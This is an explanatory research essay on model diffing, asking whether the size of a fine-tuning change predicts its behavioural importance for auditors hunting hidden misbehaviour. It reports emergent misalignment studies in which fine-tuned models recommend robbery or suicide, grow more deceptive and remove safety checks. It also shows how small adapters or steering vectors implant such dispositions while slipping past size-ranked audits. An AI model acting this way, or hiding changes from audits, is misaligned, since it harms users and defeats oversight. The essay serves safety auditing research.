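# Size of a fine-tuning change as a guide to its behavioural importance

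## Fine-tuning changes and what makes one important

Fine-tuning is further training of a working language model on a smaller set of examples, chosen to change how the model behaves. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, to teach a model the practices of a trade, or to make it refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning changes a very large number of the model's internal quantities at once, and the developer does not choose which. Training for friendliness may produce an assistant that is friendlier but also uses more exclamation marks and agrees more readily with users who are wrong.

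Model diffing is the comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning to find what changed inside it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that this should be manageable, because fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training and so its changes should be limited in scope. Even so, a comparison can produce thousands of candidate changes. Auditors, who check models for hidden or harmful behaviour, commonly examine the largest candidates first. Whether this order finds the changes that matter for behaviour depends on how one defines size and importance.

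### Inside a fine-tuned model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 6,000 health questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on the resulting sets. The obviously wrong answers were often cartoonish, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. The subtly wrong ones had more technical detail, and their errors were harder to spot.

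The model's *weights* are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) from those weights and the text so far. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice changes the weights. If a user then asks the original and fine-tuned models the same question about chest pain, their activations differ, and their answers may too.

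Most of the activations that concern auditors are in the *residual stream*, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so the stream at any point is the sum of what earlier layers have written. At each token it is a list of hundreds or many thousands of numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers often assume that a concept corresponds roughly to a *direction* in this activation space, a fixed pattern of numbers that can be present to varying degrees. The medical model might have one direction for drug dosage and another for sarcasm.

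A model seems to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions overlap and are hard to pick out by eye. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few active parts. In the notation of *CircuitSteer* (2026), the SAE turns an activation vector **h** into a much longer list **z** = ReLU(W_enc **h** + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and then rebuilds the original as W_dec **z** + b_dec. Each entry of **z** is a *latent*, one unit of the learned dictionary, with its own direction (a column of W_dec) and often a meaning that people can name. The dictionaries that *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) applies to GPT-2, a small early model, have about 32,000 latents for a residual stream of 768 numbers.

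Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a fine-tuning method called the *low-rank adapter*. It freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and learns an update BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the new matrix is W₀ + BA. The rank r is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. For a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, the width they give for GPT-3, a full update has about 151 million entries, while a rank-one update, one column times one row, has only 24,576 numbers to learn. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice for the tasks they tried.

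Researchers test whether a direction affects a model's behaviour by intervening on it. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, giving **h**′ = **h** + λ**v**, where **v** is the direction and λ the strength. *Ablation* removes the direction, for instance by subtracting a latent's contribution at every token. If ablating a latent in the medical model restores sound advice, the latent contributed to the bad advice.

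*KL divergence* measures how much one model's next-token probabilities differ from another's. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over all possible tokens, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a patient asks whether it is safe to stop antibiotics early. The original model gives "No" a probability of 0.9 and "Yes" 0.1, while the tuned model gives each 0.5. The divergence of the tuned model (P) from the original (Q) is then about 0.51, using natural logarithms. The same shift between "Hi" and "Hello" would also give 0.51, because KL divergence measures how much the probabilities changed without accounting for whether the change matters.

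### Emergent misalignment

The medical model became a standard case because its bad behaviour extends beyond medicine. According to Wang and colleagues, Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding requests paired with insecure code made it give malicious answers to prompts unrelated to code. Betley's team named the effect *emergent misalignment*. Wang and colleagues reproduced it and extended it to wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance; training on correct advice in the same fields did not cause it. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the original model, when asked for ten quick ways to make money, suggested freelance work first, while a copy trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank first. Models tuned on bad medical advice also give harmful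 answers about relationships, gender roles and politics, according to *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026). The effect is real but more fragile than early accounts suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it with financial advice. However, a related finding, that a little good data can quickly realign a misaligned model, largely disappeared once they matched the good and bad answers for length.

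### Behavioural importance

A *disposition* is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, such as malice towards users, deference, or a readiness to refuse. A preference for bullet points may also show up everywhere, but it is a habit of format. The *behavioural importance* of a change is how much it alters conduct that an auditor cares about. An auditor judges this by undoing the change in the new model or adding it to the old one. Behavioural importance covers several quantities that can vary independently.

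One sign that a change is important is the strength of its causal effect on behaviour. Wang and colleagues required that steering towards a latent make the original model misbehave more, and that steering away from it make the misaligned model misbehave less. They also limited the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, since steering hard enough along almost any direction will garble a model's output. The strength of the effect can differ between models. OpenAI reports that steering away from one latent almost completely suppressed misalignment in the insecure-code model but not in a model trained on bad legal information.

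Breadth is the range of situations in which the effect appears. Emergent misalignment is broad by definition, though Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, call it uneven across evaluation questions. Rao and colleagues saw no strong signal on a standard test made of harmful requests; the misaligned models gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but their responses to openly harmful ones hardly changed. Individual latents have even narrower effects. When Wang and colleagues steered a model with a latent for toxic characters, it recommended illegal acts more often but made no more factual errors.

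A model's failures can be severe even when they are limited to a few areas, and an average over prompts makes such failures look mild. Wang and colleagues also examined a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse requests. It scored only 7% on their misalignment test, and its failures were limited to a few areas, but in around half of them it recommended suicide to a user who had asked an ordinary question about a life problem.

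A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 conversations will probably not show up in a test of a few hundred answers, but it would occur a thousand times a day on a service with ten million daily conversations. A test can also miss a behaviour because its questions cover other things. Models that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on coding tasks scored 0% on the main misalignment test of 44 prompts, but on separate tests they were more deceptive and more likely to remove safety checks.

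There is no agreed formula for combining these quantities, so a result showing that large changes have strong effects on one set of questions does not establish how size relates to severe or rare misconduct.

### The argument from the top of the list

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, describe what an auditor may face: a model with several unknown behaviours, some of them harmless traits of style and others harmful, with signals that may be weak, dependent on context or deliberately concealed. They cite an auditing exercise with 52 hidden biases in which some teams failed even after tens of researcher-hours. Innocent training data does not make the check unnecessary either, since *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) points to earlier evidence that tuning on benign instructions can weaken a model's safety behaviour. With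 so much to look through and so few hours, the order of the list decides what the auditor sees. The worry about size can then be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. Reviewers inspect only the highest-ranked changes.
2. They rank the changes by size.
3. A small change can alter a disposition.
4. Ordinary fine-tuning produces many larger changes of little consequence.

The conclusion is that changes to dispositions fall below the cut, where nobody looks.

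Published practice supports the claim that reviewers read only the top of the ranking. Wang and colleagues started with an SAE of 2.1 million latents, selected 1,000 for steering and studied ten closely. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) examined three latents per model from dictionaries of about 17,000 to 20,000.

Both groups shortlisted latents by size but measured it differently. Wang and colleagues used the activation difference, the rise in a latent's average activity after fine-tuning. Kassem and colleagues used the decoder-norm ratio, which compares the lengths of a latent's two direction vectors in a dictionary built on both models (a crosscoder). Kocher and colleagues, who work with outputs alone, rank tokens by how often they appear among the largest increases in the model's next-token scores. A change can rank high on one of these measures and low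 on another, so calling a change "small" requires naming the measure. Size can also be used only as a first filter. Wang and colleagues used activation difference to select 1,000 latents for testing, then chose the final ten by the effect of steering. A latent ranked 1,001st would have gone untested even if it was causal.

Kassem and colleagues assert that small changes can alter a model's dispositions, describing shifts that are small in activation magnitude but have outsized effects on behaviour. Rank-one adapters that make a model broadly malicious also support this view. However, Kassem and colleagues justify reading only three latents by saying that the effects of fine-tuning typically sit in one or two dominant ones. If that holds generally, a change that is small by one measure ranks at the top by another, and a better choice of measure would resolve much of the worry about missing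 small but important changes.

The evidence that an important change can be accompanied by many larger but unimportant ones so far comes from individual cases. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) includes a model trained to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. Neither of the two diffing methods compared detected this. Both instead reported, correctly, that answers had become shorter and less detailed, with occasional breakdowns. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a method that describes activation differences in words performed worse than the best alternative on emergent misalignment, possibly partly because its descriptions focused more on the format of the text than on the subject of the fine-tuning.

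The premise about larger, inconsequential changes is more plausible for broad fine-tunes than for narrow ones. The medical model is narrow. It was trained on a single kind of content, and its misbehaviour is conspicuous. Wang and colleagues note that in such a setting one would expect the misaligned representations to be among the most salient changes. Chat-tuning is broad. It teaches greetings, layout, turn-taking, refusal and much else together, so a shift in disposition occurs alongside many more changes. An experiment on a narrow fine-tune therefore tests the premise only weakly.

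Because a small change can alter a disposition, auditors can miss such a change. To conclude that they usually do, one would still have to show that changes to dispositions are typically small by the measure in use, and that larger idle changes outnumber the places on the shortlist. A disposition may also leave several traces. Wang and colleagues found ten latents that could each steer misalignment, and an auditor who finds any one of them has a lead.

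### Three strengths of the claim

People who distrust size as a guide may have any of three claims in mind, and they need different evidence.

The mildest claim is that the size of a fine-tuning change does not determine its importance. One well-documented small change with a serious effect would show this, as would one large change with no effect on behaviour.

A stronger claim is that knowing the size of a change barely helps in predicting its effect. Single cases cannot establish this. Researchers would need to measure the effects of changes sampled from the whole range of sizes, but they usually steer only the latents that changed most. The steering tests by Wang and colleagues, for example, were limited to 1,000 candidate latents, so they cannot show how many causal latents lay outside that set.

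The strongest claim is that ranking changes by size systematically places important ones lower than a random ordering would. This would require a mechanism that pushes them down the ranking. Kassem and colleagues propose one for the ordinary crosscoder, whose training rewards it for reconstructing frequent features shared by both models over rare, faint shifts. Their argument concerns one tool under narrow fine-tuning and does not automatically apply to other measures of size.

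Auditors could miss most of the important latents even if the strongest claim is false. A random draw of 1,000 latents from 2.1 million would have a one in 2,100 chance of including any given latent. If ranking by size put one in ten of the important latents in the top 1,000, it would do 210 times better than chance, and size would be a highly informative guide. Auditors who read only those 1,000 would still miss nine in ten of the important latents.

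## Why the size of a change and its effect come apart

Fine-tuning can change a latent a lot while barely altering the model's answers, because later layers may respond only weakly to that latent. The same layers may respond strongly to another latent that has hardly changed. The effect of a change is roughly its size multiplied by the strength of this response, which a ranking by size leaves out.

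### Sensitivity times change

Let S be a score for some behaviour, such as the log-odds that the medical model gives a harmful answer rather than a sound one. Let Δzᵢ be the change in latent i's activation after fine-tuning. Let gᵢ be the *sensitivity* of the score to that latent, meaning how much S rises per unit of activation for a very small increase (the partial derivative ∂S/∂zᵢ). To first order, the change in the score is the sum over all latents of sensitivity times change:

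ΔS ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ Δzᵢ

Suppose that a latent for bulleted lists rises by 5 and has a sensitivity of 0.02, while a latent for reckless advice rises by 0.3 and has a sensitivity of 3. The list latent adds 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 to the log-odds of a harmful answer, and the reckless-advice latent adds 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Together they multiply the odds by about 2.7, and the reckless-advice latent accounts for 90% of the rise in log-odds even though it moved far less.

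The formula's terms can be positive or negative, so the effects of two influential latents can cancel out. The formula holds only for small changes, and it covers only the effects that pass through the latents, whereas fine-tuning also alters the later layers and therefore the sensitivities. Attribution, which estimates what each latent contributed to an output, uses the same product.

In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random vectors to GPT-2's activations and measured how much the model's prediction loss changed. The length of the vector correlated only weakly with the change in loss. The gradient multiplied by the vector, which accounts for sensitivity as well as size, generally predicted the change better, especially in later layers and for smaller vectors. The effect of a given perturbation could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending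 on its direction. However, fine-tuning does not push activations in random directions, so sensitivity may vary less among the changes that auditors see.

### From parameters to probabilities

A similar calculation links a change in the weights to a change in the model's output. Write θ for the model's parameters as one long list, and **d** for the change that fine-tuning makes to them. The KL divergence between the old and new models is zero when **d** is zero and cannot go below that, so this point is a minimum and the slope there is zero too. The first term that can matter is therefore the curvature. *FAdam* (2024) includes the full derivation, which ends in

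KL ≈ ½ **d**ᵀF**d**

Here **d**ᵀ is **d** written as a row, and F is the *Fisher information matrix*. The entry Fᵢⱼ is the average, over texts and the model's own next-token predictions, of the derivative of the log-probability with respect to parameter i times its derivative with respect to parameter j. Equivalently, F is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the KL divergence, as *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) explains. The product **d**ᵀF**d** is the sum of dᵢFᵢⱼdⱼ over all pairs of parameters. If F is zero off its diagonal, this becomes the sum of Fᵢᵢdᵢ² over all parameters, and Fᵢᵢ is the sensitivity to the squared change in parameter i.

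Take a model with two directions, a flat one with sensitivity 0.01 and a steep one with sensitivity 4:

- A change of length 10 in the flat direction gives ½ × 0.01 × 10² = 0.5.
- A change of length 1 in the steep direction gives ½ × 4 × 1² = 2.

Suppose fine-tuning makes two changes at once: one in a flat direction, where the output is less sensitive, and one in a steep direction that is a tenth as long but adds four times as much KL divergence. The flat change accounts for 99% of the squared length but only 20% of the KL divergence, so an auditor who kept only the largest component would miss most of the effect on the output.

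The approximation is exact only in the limit of very small changes, and a KL of 2 is not small. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, measured the effect of larger changes, though to activations rather than weights. They pushed the layer 6 activations of the smallest GPT-2 along various directions, by lengths from 0 to 101. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average. At equal lengths, the directions of SAE latents changed the output more than uniformly random directions did. Along the directions of SAE reconstruction errors, the KL divergence typically stayed nearly flat at first and then rose roughly linearly. A sensitivity measured close to zero would miss most of that rise. To find the effect of a large change, an auditor has to intervene on the model and measure the result.

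### Size has no fixed unit

A low-rank adapter adds the product BA to a weight matrix. Multiplying every entry of B by 10 and dividing every entry of A by 10 changes the size of both factors but leaves their product, and so the model's answer to every prompt, the same. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) gives the general rule that, for any invertible matrix C, the factors BC and C⁻¹A yield the same adapter as B and A. We therefore can't infer anything definite about what an adapter does from the size of a single factor. Training doesn't remove this ambiguity, since most common optimisers treat equivalent pairs of factors differently, according to *LoRA Done RITE* (2024).

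An auditor can avoid this trap by measuring the product BA, but sensitivity used alone has the same defect. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled paired weight matrices inside trained models without changing their predictions, then ranked the models' attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) by the size of their gradients. In one sentiment classifier, ranking the heads before and after rescaling led to different deletions in four of 22 cases. After deletion, one version was 50.92% accurate and the other 94.84%, the widest gap in 14 such tests. Kim also proves that rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads, provided no gradient is zero. The eight public models that Kim checked needed only mild corrections to balance their paired matrices, by factors between 0.837 and 1.077, so the worst cases probably require deliberate rescaling or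 a compression tool that rescales weights as a side effect.

This rescaling does not change the product of size and sensitivity, because when a weight becomes ten times larger, the gradient with respect to it becomes ten times smaller.

One can also define length so that it accounts for sensitivity. *Information-Geometric Optimization Algorithms* (2011) describes a distance, based on F, that equals the square root of twice the KL divergence for models very close together. By that measure, the flat change in the example has length 1 and the steep change has length 2, so the longer change also has the larger effect. This distance does not depend on how the model is parameterized. But F has an entry for every pair of parameters, which means a billion billion entries for a model with a billion parameters. People therefore usually keep only the diagonal, and Kim counts diagonal estimates among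 the quantities that rescaling can change.

The scale of activations also varies within a model. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 48 layers, the residual stream lengthens by about 4.5% per layer through most of the network, which makes it nearly five times as long at layer 41 as at layer 5. Each layer normalises the stream before using it, so a change of length 10 makes up a much larger share of an early layer's input than of a late layer's. Lengths also differ between tokens. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports lengths of around 3,000 for the first token of a text at layer 6 of the smallest GPT-2, where Lee and Heimersheim found typical distances of about 82. Even a single latent has no natural scale, because halving its activation and doubling the length of its direction leaves the reconstruction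 unchanged. Braun and colleagues fix the scale by setting every direction to length 1.

### Three gaps between size and importance

Measuring every fine-tuning change in the same unit does not make a ranking by size reliable. An auditor who treats a large change as important makes three inferences, each of which can fail on its own. The auditor infers from the size of the change that the model's output has changed, from the output that its disposition has changed, and from the disposition that the change is important.

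*Measuring and regularizing networks in function space* (2018) compared how far networks' parameters moved during training with how far their outputs moved. It found no consistent positive correlation, and between successive passes through the training data the correlation was negative for most of the run. Braun and colleagues found a similar mismatch in GPT-2's activations. They took the direction along which activations vary most before layer 10 and, at every token after the first, replaced the activation's component in that direction with the component from an unrelated text. The KL divergence from the normal output was only 0.01, less than for any of the next 29 directions ranked by variance. This direction ranks first largely because of extreme values at the first token, which the intervention left unchanged.

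**From output to disposition.** A change in output probabilities may reflect only a different choice of synonyms or punctuation. Suppose fine-tuning raises the chance that a sentence ends in an exclamation mark rather than a full stop from 5% to 95%. The KL divergence of the tuned model from the original is then about 2.65 at each sentence end, or 26.5 over an answer of ten sentences. Suppose it also raises the chance that the answer opens with a dangerous instruction from 0.1% to 10%. That adds only about 0.37 if both models would continue in the same way after such an opening. The punctuation change therefore contributes some 70 times as much to the total as the change that could hurt someone. An auditor can avoid this problem by using a score S for the disposition itself, but must then already know which disposition to look for.

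Research on *forgetting*, the loss of old skills during fine-tuning, gives some idea of how well output change predicts behaviour. *RL's Razor* (2025) compared many candidate predictors. The KL divergence between the original and tuned models on the new task scored 0.96, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Activation change scored 0.52, and three measures of weight change scored between 0.34 and 0.58, the highest being a distance adjusted by Fisher information. Output change was therefore a much better predictor than internal change, but the strongest evidence came from small networks on synthetic tasks. In language models, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and the drop in performance on other tasks. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset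 and often a negative one on another, each based on only six training runs. Forgetting is also easier to predict than malice, because test scores measure it directly.

A fine-tune might make a model open 60% of its answers with a caveat, up from 20%, and encourage self-harm in one conversation in a thousand. The first is by far the larger shift in disposition, but the second is worse. That is a judgement about consequences, so no measurement of weights, activations or probabilities can establish it. F and the KL divergence are also averages over a chosen set of texts, so they can miss rare failures, just as behavioural tests can.

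### The precedent of pruning

Decades ago, engineers encountered the mismatch between the size of a change and its effect on output when *pruning* networks, which means deleting weights from a trained network to make it smaller and faster. Setting a weight of 0.3 to zero is a change of size 0.3, so deleting the smallest weights first assumes that the smallest changes do the least damage.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), set out to replace the assumption that "magnitude equals saliency", where the *saliency* of a weight is the rise in training error when someone deletes it. Measuring this for every weight would have taken too long, so they estimated it from a Taylor expansion of the error. In a fully trained network the error is at a minimum, which removes the linear term. They also ignored interactions between weights and all terms beyond the quadratic. What remains,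 for a weight uₖ, is

sₖ = ½ hₖₖ uₖ²

where hₖₖ is the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight. It has the same form as the calculation for the flat and steep directions, with training error in place of KL divergence.

"Optimal Brain Damage" reports a test of saliency, an estimate of how much deleting a weight would raise a network's error, on a handwritten-digit recogniser with 2,578 adjustable parameters. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the error much less than deleting them in order of magnitude, while deleting them at random raised it too much to show on the same graph. In this network, magnitude was a worse guide to a weight's importance than saliency, but far better than chance.

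Hassibi and Stork found that weights interacted strongly in every problem they examined, so the effect of deleting one depended on the others. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, they argued that Le Cun and colleagues had simplified too much. Hassibi and Stork's method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the full matrix H of second derivatives and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion. The saliency of weight q is w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq), where w_q is the weight's value and [H⁻¹]_qq is the qth diagonal entry of the inverse of H.

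Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each deleted a different weight from a nine-weight network that had learned XOR, a rule whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon still solved the problem, and retraining could not restore the other two. From other starting points, the simpler methods sometimes deleted the right weight. On three benchmark logic problems, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

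Hassibi and Stork also pointed out that pruning by magnitude assumes the Hessian H is proportional to the identity matrix, so that the error is equally sensitive in every direction. They add that the Fisher matrix F replaces H if one measures error by KL divergence. An auditor who ranks weight changes by their norm makes the same assumption about F.

The precedent is less helpful on dispositions, because both papers judged weights by their effect on error. Le Cun and colleagues saw the limits of that standard when they used saliency as a guide to remove an entire layer from an earlier digit network. The squared error on the training set rose tenfold, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits. They took this as a sign that squared error was not the best objective for the task.

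### Dictionaries trained for function

With sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the assumption about size enters during training, before anyone ranks anything. An ordinary SAE learns to minimise the squared distance between the activations and its reconstruction of them, plus a penalty for using many latents at once. Omitting a pattern with small activations adds little to that distance, even if the model's answers depend on the pattern. When the dictionary has limited room, training can leave out such a pattern, and it will then be missing from the auditor's list.

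Braun and colleagues instead feed the SAE's reconstruction back into the frozen model, run the remaining layers, and train the SAE to minimise the KL divergence between the resulting output and the original one. They call this *end-to-end* training. At layer 6 of GPT-2, an end-to-end SAE needed about 28 active latents per token to keep the rise in the model's prediction loss to roughly 0.145, compared with about 69 for an ordinary SAE.

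One weakness of the method is that an SAE can match the output by sending the computation along a different route from the one the model normally takes. Dictionaries trained from different random starting points also shared few latents. Braun and colleagues therefore tried a version also trained to reproduce the activations in later layers. It used about 37 latents per token, gave stable results across starting points, and kept most of the gain. It also largely left out the high-variance direction that had little effect on GPT-2's output. In one region of a map of the layer-10 latents, only two of its latents pointed away from that direction, compared with 593 in the ordinary dictionary. All the end-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

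It is less certain whether end-to-end dictionaries find more influential latents. Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2 along latent directions from end-to-end and ordinary SAEs and found that the end-to-end directions did not change the output more; those from the plain end-to-end SAE changed it least. They suspect that end-to-end directions are more evenly spread through activation space, closer to random ones. Olmo and colleagues had better results with an SAE that still learns to reconstruct activations but selects which latents to use partly by activation times gradient. Steering with its latents raised the probability of the associated tokens more than five times as much, on average, as steering with a comparable SAE's latents, mostly because fewer of its latents did nothing.

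These experiments used small models and did not compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Training on KL divergence also addresses only the gap between the size of a change and its effect on the model's output, because a dictionary that preserves next-token probabilities must also preserve the model's punctuation.

### When size ranks effects correctly

If the output is equally sensitive in every direction, with sensitivity s, the Fisher formula becomes ½s times the squared length of **d**. A longer change then always has a larger effect, so ranking by size is correct. Ranking by size can also be correct when sensitivities differ moderately. If no direction is more than k times as sensitive as another, and the directions do not interact, a change more than √k times as long as another must have the larger effect. For the flat and steep directions, k is 400, so the flat change would have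 the larger effect if it were more than 20 times as long as the steep one. Size is therefore a more reliable guide when the changes differ greatly in length.

Training itself may also make the size of a parameter's change correspond to its effect. In one step of plain gradient descent, each parameter moves in proportion to the gradient of the training loss. Its contribution to reducing the loss is the gradient times the movement, which is proportional to the movement squared, so the parameters that move most also reduce the training loss most. This relationship weakens over many steps and under optimisers such as Adam, which make the step sizes of different parameters more similar. It also applies to effects on the training loss, not to effects on malice. For the medical model the two are close, because it was trained on bad advice. In chat-tuning, much of the loss may come from layout and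 phrasing, and the largest movements may mostly affect those.

Some results on narrow fine-tunes fit this reasoning. Kassem and colleagues report that intervening on latents below the very top of their size ranking consistently failed to change behaviour. In one model, which had become misaligned after training on extreme-sports advice, two of the three top-ranked latents had a measurable effect and the third had none. Kassem and colleagues ranked latents by decoder-norm ratio, and each of their models had learned a single kind of content. Under these conditions, a few changes are most likely to stand out in size from the rest.

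## Rank and weight norm: small adapters that change dispositions

Researchers have made language models broadly malicious with fine-tuning updates of as few as about 19,000 trainable parameters. These updates are the best-known evidence that a small change can alter a disposition. But "small" may refer to an update's *rank*, the number of independent directions in which it can change a layer's output, or to its *norm*, the overall size of the change to the weights. An experiment can show that a low-rank update is enough to alter a disposition without showing anything about the update's norm.

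### How a rank-one adapter works

Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, has 48 layers and a residual stream of 5,120 numbers. Each layer has a block called the MLP, which expands a token's activation to 13,824 numbers, processes them, and compresses the result back to 5,120 with a weight matrix called the *down-projection*. The model then adds the down-projection's output to the residual stream.

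A rank-one adapter on the down-projection consists of a vector **a** with 13,824 entries and a vector **b** with 5,120. At every token, three things happen:

1. The adapter multiplies each entry of **a** by the matching entry of the MLP's activation **x** and adds up the results, which gives a single number, s = **a**ᵀ**x**.
2. It multiplies **b** by s.
3. The model adds s**b** to the usual output of the down-projection, and so to the residual stream.

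The adapter can therefore push the residual stream only along **b** or directly against it, and **a** determines how strongly it pushes at each token. In effect, the adapter is a steering vector whose strength depends on the text. If s is 2 at "dosage" and 0.1 at "the", the push is twenty times as strong at "dosage".

The two vectors have 18,944 numbers between them. The down-projection has about 70.8 million and the whole model about 14.8 billion, so the adapter trains one number for every 780,000 in the model.

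A rank-one update can still have a large norm. The usual norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which for a rank-one update equals the length of **a** times the length of **b**. If both have length 10, the norm is 100. A change that randomly adds or subtracts 0.001 at each of the 70.8 million entries will almost certainly have the full rank of 5,120, but its norm is only about 8.4.

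### Misalignment from nine adapters

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, credit Turner and colleagues with showing that low-rank adapters can cause emergent misalignment, and Soligo and colleagues with finding similar misalignment directions in separately trained models. In one experiment, Soligo, Turner and colleagues placed nine rank-one adapters on the down-projections of nine layers of Qwen2.5-14B and trained them on bad medical advice. The model then gave misaligned answers to general questions 11.25% of the time. An answer counted as misaligned if GPT-4o scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

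Nine such adapters have about 170,000 parameters. The same team also trained a version with rank-32 adapters on all seven weight matrices of every layer, about 138 million parameters in total, which gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. That version had about 800 times as many parameters as the nine adapters, but its rate of misaligned answers was only about two-thirds higher. This is evidence about rank and parameter count, but it does not establish that the nine adapters had a small norm.

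The team then looked for the misalignment in the model's activations. At each layer, they took the difference between the average activations for misaligned and aligned answers, which gave them a *mean-difference direction*. Ablating each layer's own direction reduced misaligned answers from 11.25% to 0%, and ablating a single direction at every layer reduced them to 1%. Ablating a direction from this medical model also reduced misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5% in a rank-32 model trained on reckless extreme-sports advice. When the team added the directions to the original chat model, up to half of its answers became misaligned, with the strongest effects in the middle layers.

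Different adapters had different functions. The team used the strengths of the nine adapters (the s values) to predict the kind of answer the model was giving. Two adapters were enough to distinguish bad medical answers from other bad answers, while six helped distinguish bad answers from good ones outside medicine. Steering with subsets of the adapters supported this division. An auditor who examined only the two medical adapters might conclude that the fault was confined to medicine.

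### Different directions with similar effects

The adapters write very little along the misalignment direction, even though removing that direction removes the misalignment. The team trained a model with a single rank-one adapter and compared the adapter's output vector **b** with the mean-difference direction at the same layer. Their *cosine similarity* was 0.04, on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular and −1 that they are opposed. Two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in absolute value, so the overlap is very slight but above chance. Yet both vectors cause misalignment, and the changes they produce in later layers have a cosine of 0.42.

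Soligo and colleagues suggest that both vectors may contain the same misalignment direction, along with much that is unrelated. For example, suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and an unrelated part of length 4.9, and the unrelated parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. The cosine between the two vectors is then 1/25, or 0.04. If later layers preserve the shared part in full but shrink the unrelated parts to about a quarter of their length, the cosine rises to 0.42.

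They tested this idea by removing the mean-difference direction from **b** itself, and misalignment fell by 30%. If the cosine for that adapter was also about 0.04, the part they removed made up 4% of the vector's length, or 0.16% of its squared length. That would be a large effect from a small change, although the result comes from one adapter. It also fits poorly with the simple calculation, in which the removal would take away only 4% of the shared part. Either behaviour does not respond in proportion to the vector's strength, or the mean-difference direction contains less unrelated material than **b** does.

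Removing the same direction from the residual stream at that layer reduced misalignment by 76%, so **b** probably has other components that matter too. Alternatively, the team suggests that the two vectors contain different directions that the nonlinear later layers convert into similar effects. An auditor who searched the weights for the known misalignment direction could miss such an adapter, since its output vector is nearly perpendicular to that direction.

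### Steering vectors trained on one example

Steering vectors are an even simpler intervention that leaves the weights unchanged. Dunefsky (2025), in *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, trained four vectors to make a coding version of Qwen2.5-14B continue the beginning of a web-server program with harmful code. Each vector was trained on one prompt and one target, such as a command that deletes every file on the server. Dunefsky then applied the vectors while the model answered unrelated questions.

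When the unsteered model was asked what it would do as ruler of the world, none of its 100 answers contained the string "surveil". Steering with each of the four vectors in turn raised that count to 2, 10, 18 and 27. With one vector, 17 of 100 answers about ideal dinner guests mentioned Hitler. The vectors alone often made the model refuse to answer, so Dunefsky added another vector to suppress refusal. The refusal-suppressing vector alone caused far less misalignment.

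A steering vector adds the same 5,120 numbers at every token where it is applied, so the experiment shows that a single fixed direction is enough to change the model's behaviour. It doesn't show that a weak vector is enough, because the experimenter sets the strength. When Dunefsky increased the strength of one vector, misaligned answers at first became more common. At high strengths the model's behaviour became narrower, and it began to write code and talk about hacking in answer to a question about ruling the world. The evidence for this pattern is word counts for one vector and one question.

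In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Cao, Lou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the original and tuned models on the same 6,000 coding requests, and averaged the difference in their activations to get a vector. They then added this vector to the original model. On a set of 313 forbidden requests, the original model gave no coherent harmful answers, the tuned model gave them 19.81% of the time, and the steered original did so 23.32% of the time. On another set of 300, the rates were 28.67% for the tuned model and 35.33% for the steered one.

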